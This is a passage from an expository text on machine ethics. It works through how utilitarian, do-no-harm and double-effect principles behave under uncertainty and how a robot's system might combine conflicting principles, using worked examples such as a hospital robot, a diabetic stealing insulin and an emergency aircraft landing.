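If the car doesn't look first, the utilitarian verdict depends on how the designer combines the two columns. A rule that compares worst cases permits only going straight, and one that compares best cases permits only swerving. If the columns are equally probable, going straight and swerving tie at an average of one death. Looking first is better than either, with an average of half a death. In the actual situation, the road is not empty, so a car that looks first goes straight.

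Looking can also change a do-no-harm verdict. Suppose that going straight counts as refraining, and that the principle forbids any option that causes a death in some situation the car considers possible. The principle then forbids swerving until the car looks and finds the road empty. Swerving becomes permissible at that point, although only the car's knowledge has changed.

### Expected value and the chance of harm

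If the agent can assign probabilities to the outcomes, the utilitarian principle extends in a standard way. The expected value of option a is

EV(a) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where each u is the value of a possible outcome and each p is its probability. The principle permits the options with the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this the orthodox response to uncertainty, but notes that it may give implausible weight to tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. It may also have trouble accommodating absolute moral constraints.

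The do-no-harm principle has no standard extension to uncertain outcomes. A designer can forbid any action that might cause harm, forbid only actions whose probability of harm is above a threshold, or weigh the probability of harm against the benefits. In a constructed example, a hospital robot can deliver medicine along a quiet corridor or a busy one, or stay where it is. Colliding with someone is worth −500.

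| | Stay | Quiet corridor | Busy corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of a collision | 0 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Expected harm | 0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Expected value | 0 | 7.5 | 10 |

The rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | Permits |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Busy corridor |
| Forbid every chance of harm | Stay |
| Forbid chances above 1% | Stay, quiet corridor |
| Count expected harm twice | Quiet corridor |

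A rule that forbids any chance of harm would forbid both deliveries even if the chance of a collision were one in a billion. Almost anything a robot does near people carries some chance of harm, so the rule would leave it able to do almost nothing. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* reports that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson rejects this approach as too restrictive. Forbidding only harm that is certain would be just as bad because it would permit too much, since hardly any harm is certain in advance.

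**Setting a threshold.** A limit of 1% allows the quiet corridor, but the risks add up over several trips. If the trips are independent, the chance of at least one collision in n trips is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

The chance that somebody is hurt is about 0.998% for two trips, just below the limit, and about 1.49% for three. The rule permits each trip by itself but forbids a plan that contains all three. After 139 such trips, somebody has more likely than not been hurt, although the rule permitted each trip the robot took.

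Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object to rules that permit an action when the probability that it kills an innocent person is below a threshold. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. We aren't sure whether he is doing it on purpose, so we don't know whether he is innocent. Suppose there are two such skiers, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent, and the threshold is 5%. The rule permits shooting either one but forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%.

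A designer could apply the limit only to whole plans. The robot's third trip would then be impermissible even though it is no more dangerous than the first, and the robot could avoid the limit by planning one trip at a time. The limit also ignores the size of the benefit. It forbids taking a 1.1% risk to save a thousand people but permits taking a 0.9% risk for a trivial convenience. Raising the limit when the benefit is larger would help, but *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* warns that this could turn the rule into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

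**Weighing probabilities.** Counting expected harm twice gives the quiet corridor a score of 10 − 5 = 5 and the busy one a score of 20 − 20 = 0. As with the harm penalty λ that Richens and colleagues suggest, a large enough benefit still outweighs the harm. If the medicine delivered along the busy corridor were worth 30 instead of 20, the busy corridor would score 10 and be the only permitted option.

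Barrington (2022) describes the underlying difficulty in *Deontological decision theory*. If some amount of good can outweigh a small risk of violating a duty, a larger amount should apparently outweigh a larger risk. With double weighting, a benefit of more than 5 outweighs a 0.5% chance of a collision, and a benefit of more than 1,000 outweighs a certain collision. An absolute ban on harm that is certain to occur therefore doesn't fit with a simple weighing of small risks. Some critics conclude that we should give up absolute duties, while others have tried to build decision models that keep them.

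A designer also has to decide which probability a rule should use. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of dying without surgery and a 2% chance of dying with it. A rule that compares these two figures permits the surgery because it lowers the chance of death. But the surgery may kill a patient who would otherwise have lived. If the two risks are independent, the chance of this is 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8%. A but-for test with a 1% limit would forbid the surgery and leave the patient with the 10% risk.

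### Judging a choice in hindsight

Hansson proposes hypothetical retrospection, in which a person imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. His example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still defend the choice, because the chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple. Taking the apple means missing that chance, so under this procedure the person should toss the coin.

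*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* turns this into an algorithm. Each possible outcome, or branch, provides an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. A branch of another action defeats that argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did the branch violate a principle that the other branch did not?
2. Did the action have a greater probability of violating that principle than the other action?

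For do no harm, the program checks whether the branch caused harm where the other didn't, and whether its action was more likely to cause harm than the other action. For utilitarianism, it checks whether the other branch had higher utility, and whether the other action had higher expected utility. An action is permissible if none of its branches loses. If every action has a losing branch, the program chooses the action whose branches that don't lose have the highest total probability.

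The paper's test case is an automated library. A student starts revising the night before a test, and the library's records show that all the other students have borrowed the same book. Recommending that book would use the other students' data without their consent.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The student uses the recommended book | 0.6 |
| The student passes after using the book | 0.7 |
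| The student passes without the book | 0.3 |
| The others discover the use of their data, after a recommendation | 0.05 |

The student's chance of passing after a recommendation is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The library's choice depends on what counts morally:

| What counts | Choice |
|---|---|
| Passing, worth 1 | Recommend |
| Passing, worth 1, and discovery, worth −1 | Recommend |
| Passing, worth 1, and discovery, worth −5 | Don't recommend |
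| Passing, and discovery as immeasurably more important | Don't recommend |
| Passing, and a ban on misusing data | Don't recommend |

In the last row, the ban defeats every branch in which the library makes a recommendation. The branch in which it makes none and the test ends in failure is also defeated, because a recommendation would have made passing more likely. The paper assigns an acceptability of 0 to recommending and 0.3 to not recommending, so the library does not recommend.

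The first three choices are the same as those of an ordinary expected-value calculation. With discovery at −5, for example, recommending has an expected value of 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below 0.3. The choices match because, if action a has a lower expected value than action b, the worst branch of a is worse than the best branch of b, so the answer to both questions is yes and a loses. No branch of the action with the highest expected value can lose, because the answer to the second question is always no. So when only utility on a single scale counts, the two questions permit exactly the actions with the highest expected value.

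Similarly, if do-no-harm is the only principle, the procedure permits exactly the actions with the lowest probability of causing harm. The hospital robot would have to stay where it is, as it would under the rule that forbids any action that might cause harm. The procedure makes a difference only when it combines several principles or puts some goods in a higher class than others.

With such classes, as the paper acknowledges, even a tiny chance of a holiday can justify giving up an apple every day for life.

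### Stealing insulin

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from single actions to policies, which specify what to do in each state at each time. Each history, or possible course of events under a policy, now produces an argument. Designers can rank moral theories. If a policy does better by a higher-ranked theory, that theory blocks objections from lower-ranked theories.

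Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. In the simplest version, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each of the two hours before new insulin arrives, so he survives by waiting with a probability of 0.4² = 0.16. Stealing has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
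| Both live | 0.6 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.15 |
| Only Carla dies | 0.15 |
| Both die | 0.1 |

If each death is worth −10, stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting has −8.4, so the utilitarian principle permits only stealing. But stealing gives Carla a 25% chance of dying that she would not otherwise face. A do-no-harm principle based on the deletion test would forbid stealing if the principle ruled out every chance of harm or set a threshold below 25%. The paper itself includes an absolute rule against stealing, which any probability above zero violates.

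The experiments use a more detailed version with ten-minute steps over 200 minutes. Hal may get caught on the way, and he can leave money for Carla. The planner finds every policy that no other policy beats on all considerations at once, then picks the one with the lowest non-acceptability. Kolker and colleagues describe this number as the probability of reaching an outcome in which the choice looks wrong in hindsight. (Their formula actually counts every objection to an outcome, so it need not be a probability.)

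| Theories and ranking | Policy | Hal's expected utility | Carla's expected utility | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and no stealing equal | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and no stealing without compensation equal, Carla's welfare second | Steal and leave the most money | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 |

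Ranking Carla's welfare first in effect forbids any risk of harming her, so Hal has to wait, however small that risk is and however likely he is to die. Ranking the two equally permits the theft, though the margin is narrow on a utilitarian count, with combined expected utilities of −10.03 for stealing and −10.21 for waiting.

The rule against stealing is absolute on its own terms, but Hal still steals when the rule ranks equally with the other theories. The rule raises the non-acceptability by only 0.128. This may be the chance that Hal avoids arrest (0.8) and survives two steps (0.4 × 0.4), although the paper doesn't break the figure down. If so, the rule adds little because Hal usually dies before he can steal anything. A designer who wants a ban to be absolute therefore has to rank it first.

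Kolker and colleagues also say that non-acceptability falls partway back, from 0.237 to 0.147, when Hal can compensate Carla. But Carla's welfare also ranks below Hal's in the last row, so the compensation may not have caused the fall. With the same ranking and no rule about stealing, non-acceptability was 0.

The planner solved each version in less than a tenth of a second, but the model has only 286 combinations of state and time. The number of histories can grow exponentially in larger problems, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. The method also applies hindsight only from the end of each history, whereas Hansson would consider every moment along the way.

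## What a system can do when its principles disagree

A system with several principles needs a way to choose an option when its principles permit different ones. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of existing systems, treats how to combine ethical theories as an open question. The simplest methods work directly on the sets of options that the principles permit. Others rank violations, build a new principle from parts of several, or leave the decision to people.

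### Intersection, union and lexical order

Let EP₁ and EP₂ be two permissibility functions and Π the list of options.

- Intersection permits an option only if both principles permit it: EP₁(Π) ∩ EP₂(Π).
- Union permits an option if at least one principle permits it: EP₁(Π) ∪ EP₂(Π).
- Lexical order applies one principle to the full list and the other to the options that remain: EP₂(EP₁(Π)).

A variant of the lift case shows how much the choice matters. Robot A can lie to robot B about the lift, ask B to give it up, or stay silent. As before, on-time delivery is worth 5, late delivery 0 and B's false belief −1. This time A needs a minute to explain its errand, so asking makes the delivery slightly late, which is worth 3. Lying totals 4, asking 3 and silence 0. The utilitarian principle permits only lying, while the do-no-harm principle permits asking and silence.

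| Combination | Permits |
|---|---|
| Intersection | None |
| Union | Lie, ask, silence |
| Do no harm first, then utilitarian | Ask |
| Utilitarian first, then do no harm | None |

In the last row, the utilitarian principle rules out everything except the lie, and do no harm then rules out the lie. A designer can avoid this empty result by skipping any principle that would remove every remaining option. Applying the utilitarian principle first would then make the robot lie, while applying do no harm first would make it ask.

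The order of these two principles matters only when they conflict. Suppose some option satisfies both. It has the highest total on the full list, so it also has the highest total among the options that pass the deletion test. Applying do no harm first and then the utilitarian principle therefore leaves exactly the options that satisfy both. Applying the utilitarian principle first leaves the same options, because whether an option passes the deletion test doesn't depend on what else is on the list.

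Under intersection, adding a principle can remove permitted actions but never add any, and in the lever case two principles already leave none. Union permits both pulling and refraining in that case, so it gives no guidance. It also permits the worst actions that either principle allows, so a robot could frame the manager under the utilitarian principle and watch the child drown under do no harm.

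Putting do no harm first always leaves at least one option if the list of options is finite and includes doing nothing. But it lets any harm the agent would cause, however small, outweigh any benefit. Putting the utilitarian principle first, with the skipping rule, reduces do no harm to a tie-breaker. Do no harm would then settle few cases other than the one with one person on each track.

The survey describes another common arrangement, in which the system turns to a second theory only when the first gives no verdict. The second theory may still recommend something that conflicts with the first. In the lever case, for example, harm avoidance permits nothing. If the system then applies the utilitarian principle, it is permitted to pull the lever, which kills someone whom harm avoidance would have protected.

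A designer can also rank the parties affected instead of the principles. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) does this for a robot that sees a person walking towards a hole. Being safe scores 0, a collision 4 and falling into the hole 10. The program keeps the actions with the lowest score for humans, then chooses among those by the score for robots.

| Action | Score for the human | Score for the robot |
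|---|---|---|
| Bump into the person | 4 | 4 |
| Keep away | 10 | 0 |

When humans are ranked first, the robot bumps into the person to stop the fall, but it would keep away if robots were ranked first. The deletion test would also forbid the bump if the collision counted as a harm, because the robot would have caused it.

Dennis and colleagues note that their method can rule out an action that is bad for a high-ranked party even if it is very good for lower-ranked ones. A sum with suitable weights can have the same effect, and an earlier version of the robot used one.

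### Ranking plans by their worst violation

Instead of removing plans that violate a principle, a system can compare how seriously they do so. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, propose this for agents that may have no fully ethical plan available. Dennis and Fisher restate the main definition: an ethical policy is a finite set of principles, ranked by how unethical it is to violate each one. Their aircraft in need of an emergency landing has four principles, with the gravest first:

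1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage the aircraft.
4. Do not damage property.

The method Lindner and colleagues describe orders plans by comparing their worst violations. Landing in an empty field ranks first because it violates nothing. Landing on an empty road ties with landing in a field with power lines because both put property at risk. Landing in a field with people in it ranks last.

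Like the utilitarian principle, the ranking always leaves at least one plan from a finite list. This makes it useful in an emergency, when ruling out every plan would leave the aircraft without instructions.

However, the order treats "do not harm people" as a single principle, whether a landing hits one person or twenty. Each principle also covers both causing a violation and allowing one. In the trolley case, pulling the lever and not pulling it therefore violate the same principle. Unless the designer adds a principle about how many people are harmed, the two options tie, and the method favours neither the utilitarian nor the do-no-harm verdict.

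*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies a ranking to agents that learn from rewards. A reasoning unit derives obligations from the morally relevant facts, and priorities determine which obligations take precedence when the agent can't meet them all. Other components make sure the agent complies. Someone has to supply the priorities, as with lexical order.

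### The principle of double effect

The principle of double effect combines one condition from each of several ways of thinking about ethics. In the planning model of Lindner and colleagues, a plan is permissible if and only if it meets all five conditions in this table.

| Condition | Where it comes from | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action in the plan is bad in itself | Deontology | Met | Not met |
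| At least one goal is good | Intentions | Met | Met |
| No goal is bad | Intentions | Met | Met |
| No harm at the end is a means to a goal | Do no instrumental harm | Met | Not met |
| The final state has a positive total value | Utilitarianism | Met | Met |

The ban on harm as a means is weaker in one respect than a ban on causing harm, since it permits the death on the sidetrack. The condition on total value is weaker than the utilitarian principle because it requires a positive total, not the highest one. If the robot with enough medicine for ten patients has the goal of curing somebody, double effect allows it to treat just one, for a total of 1, although treating all ten would total 10. If every available plan has a negative total, double effect permits none of them, while the utilitarian principle permits the least bad.

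This encoding also omits part of the traditional principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a Catholic formulation that says an agent should achieve the good effect without the bad one if they can. It also reports Michael Walzer's argument that agents must accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm they foresee.

None of the five conditions of double effect requires comparing the plan with a less harmful one. Suppose the bystander at the lever also has a brake that would save all six people. Pulling the lever still meets every condition, so double effect permits killing one person unnecessarily. A designer could fix this by applying double effect first and then the utilitarian principle to the remaining plans, which would permit only braking.

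Double effect is less clear about doing nothing. In the HERA paper, Lindner and colleagues mark refraining as "not applicable" in their table of verdicts but call it permissible in the text. Read literally, their formula forbids it, because refraining has no consequences in their model and therefore has neither a good intended consequence nor a total utility above zero. A designer has to settle this before using double effect alone, because otherwise a robot that is forbidden to act could also be forbidden to refrain.

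### When a means becomes a side effect

The main objection to double effect is that the line between a means and a side effect depends on how someone describes the case. In one version of this objection, which philosophers call the problem of closeness, a harm may be so close to what the agent needs that it is hard to say whether the agent intends it.

The footbridge model shows how this affects a program. It has a single fact, "the man is dead on the track", which is worth −1 and stops the trolley. A designer could split this fact into "the man is on the track", worth 0, and "the man is dead", worth −1. The trolley then stops because his body is on the track, whether or not he dies. If the program deletes his death from the effects of the push, the five still survive, so his death is now a side effect. The push then fails only the condition that an action must not be bad in itself. If the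 designer treats pushing as neutral, as some researchers do, double effect permits it.

The utilitarian total is 4 under both descriptions. The same problem occurs in reverse with the smart home that did not turn on the lights during a fire. Moving the cost of electricity to a later fact changed that cost from a forbidden means to a tolerable side effect.

A designer's own moral judgement of an act might also influence how they describe it to the program. Research by Joshua Knobe, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. For example, someone who diverts a trolley onto a worker may seem to intend the worker's death if they do it to save a rare wildflower, but only to foresee it if they do it to save five people. If designers label facts this way, the program only returns the judgement they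 started with.

Warren Quinn replies by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims to further its purpose through their involvement. The man on the bridge is involved in this way, whether or not his death is useful. The person on the sidetrack isn't, because the plan would work just as well if the track were empty. Separating the man's death from his involvement therefore makes no difference.

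A program could use Quinn's test only if it recorded whom each fact involves, and HERA's models don't contain persons. The test may also cover cases its defenders don't want it to, such as a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others. He uses his own body as a shield, so he involves himself directly. Quinn doesn't forbid all such acts, but he requires a larger benefit to justify them.

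Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, looks for the answer in our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. On this view, if people would ordinarily say that pushing someone in front of a trolley is killing him, a designer can't make the death incidental by splitting a fact. This is plausible for the footbridge case, but it gives a program no way to work out the ordinary description. Someone has to supply it, and it may be unclear in new situations.

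The deletion test has the same weakness as double effect, since its verdict on the self-driving car changed when the designer described the driver's injury differently. A practical precaution with either principle is to run it on several reasonable descriptions of a case and have a person review the case if the verdicts differ.

### Asking people

Lindner and colleagues built HERA with several principles partly so that a robot could recognise moral uncertainty. When the principles disagree, they propose that the robot show it is unsure, hesitate and ask people what they think is right. They also expect more people to accept an option that several principles permit. A designer could combine these ideas by having the robot act on its own when at least one option satisfies every principle, and ask people when none does.

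Asking takes time, however, and the answer may come too late. If a robot waits at the trolley lever, the five die, just as they would if it followed the do-no-harm principle. The designer therefore still has to choose what the robot does until someone answers.

The care robot also has to ask the right person. If it asked Mr Smith whether it should lie to him about the junkyard, the lie would no longer work. It could ask his doctor or his family, but they might care more about his health than about his right to the truth.

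Questions are most useful when the disagreement comes from missing information about values, as in HERA's example of a robot that must bake a cake or kill three people. The table gives the robot's confidence that each principle permits each action, first after it has seen people praise a cake and then after it has also seen them condemn a death.

| Principle | Bake, after praise | Kill, after praise | Bake, after both | Kill, after both |
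|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Double effect | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Pareto | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

After the praise, double effect and the Pareto principle favour baking, but the utilitarian principle does not settle the choice. After both observations, all three favour baking. The robot learned only what people value, so nobody had to choose between the principles. Learning what people value wouldn't help in the lever case, where the principles conflict even though everyone agrees that all six lives have value.

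### Explaining which principle a robot follows

People can settle a disagreement between principles only if they understand what each one implies. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues describe a system that explains these implications. A user asks why the robot chose plan A rather than plan B and names a principle. The system looks for a plan that includes the user's suggestion and satisfies that principle. If there is none, it drops the principle, finds a plan that includes the suggestion, and explains why that plan is impermissible.

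In the paper's example, a railway conductor asks why the system didn't pull the lever. Under do no harm, it answers that pulling would cause one person's death, while refraining doesn't cause the deaths of the five. The conductor asks again under the utilitarian principle, learns that this principle permits pulling, and decides to pull. The explanations make the choice clear, but a user who can pick a principle after seeing its verdict has the same freedom as under union.

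To test the explanations, Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, after excluding those who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. (The published sizes of the six groups add up to 242.) Each participant read a robot's judgement of the lever case with a reason based on one of three principles:

- **Deontology:** pulling a lever is not bad in itself.
- **Utilitarianism:** saving five lives is better than saving one.
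- **Do no harm:** pulling the lever causes a death.

For each principle, one group read only a judgement about pulling, and another also read a contrasting judgement about refraining. Regardless of their own opinions, participants then rated how likely the robot was to give each of four verdicts on the footbridge case.

People thought the robot was more likely to permit pushing if they had read the utilitarian reason than if they had read either of the other reasons. All these differences were significant at p < 0.0001. Participants seem to have applied the reason they read to the new case. They can't have relied only on the robot's first verdict, because it permitted pulling the lever under both deontology and utilitarianism.

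The contrasting judgement generally made the effects larger, but not significantly. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may have worked out the contrast themselves.

The study covers one pair of cases and three simple principles, and leaves out double effect. Deontology and do-no-harm both forbid pushing the man, so the footbridge case is a poor test of whether people can tell those two principles apart. All the groups received some explanation, so the results show that different reasons lead to different predictions, but not how well people would have predicted without an explanation.

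### Does a combination rule only move the moral choice?

A sceptic could object that none of these methods resolves a moral disagreement. In the lift case, ranking "do no harm" first makes A ask, while ranking the utilitarian principle first makes A lie. Choosing the order therefore decides the verdict, so people who disagree about the lie will disagree about the order.

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) makes the related complaint that lists of moral rules often need further judgement to handle conflicts and exceptions. For example, a rule against harm would forbid a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient unless the designer qualified it.

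Someone does have to make a moral choice, as the objection says, but the same is true of a system with a single principle. Whoever writes a purely utilitarian program has decided every conflict with do no harm in favour of utilitarianism. With a separate combination rule, people can at least see that choice and change it without rewriting the principles. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) proposes a common format for theories so that an agent can switch between them easily, and the person or business using the agent chooses the theory.

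People who reject each other's principles may still accept a common procedure, as voters accept an election they lose. But a committed utilitarian has little reason to accept a rule that always puts do-no-harm first, because she would lose every conflict. She might accept a robot that consults the people affected, since she would win some of the time.

People may not understand the choice even when it is visible. The values in the smart home looked reasonable until a fire broke out at night. For systems that learn their users' values, Dennis and Fisher suggest repeated checks against standard scenarios, with a warning if the learned preferences seem contrary to ordinary ethics. The same checks could test a combination rule, but someone would have to decide the right answer for each scenario.

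Olson tries to reduce the number of such decisions by replacing the list of rules with a single test from Kant, which is close to the generalization principle that rules out stealing a watch. The program needs no rule against lying to reject a false promise to repay a loan, but it does need facts about how people would respond if such promises were common. Kant's test is also a moral principle, and a utilitarian would have to be persuaded to adopt it.
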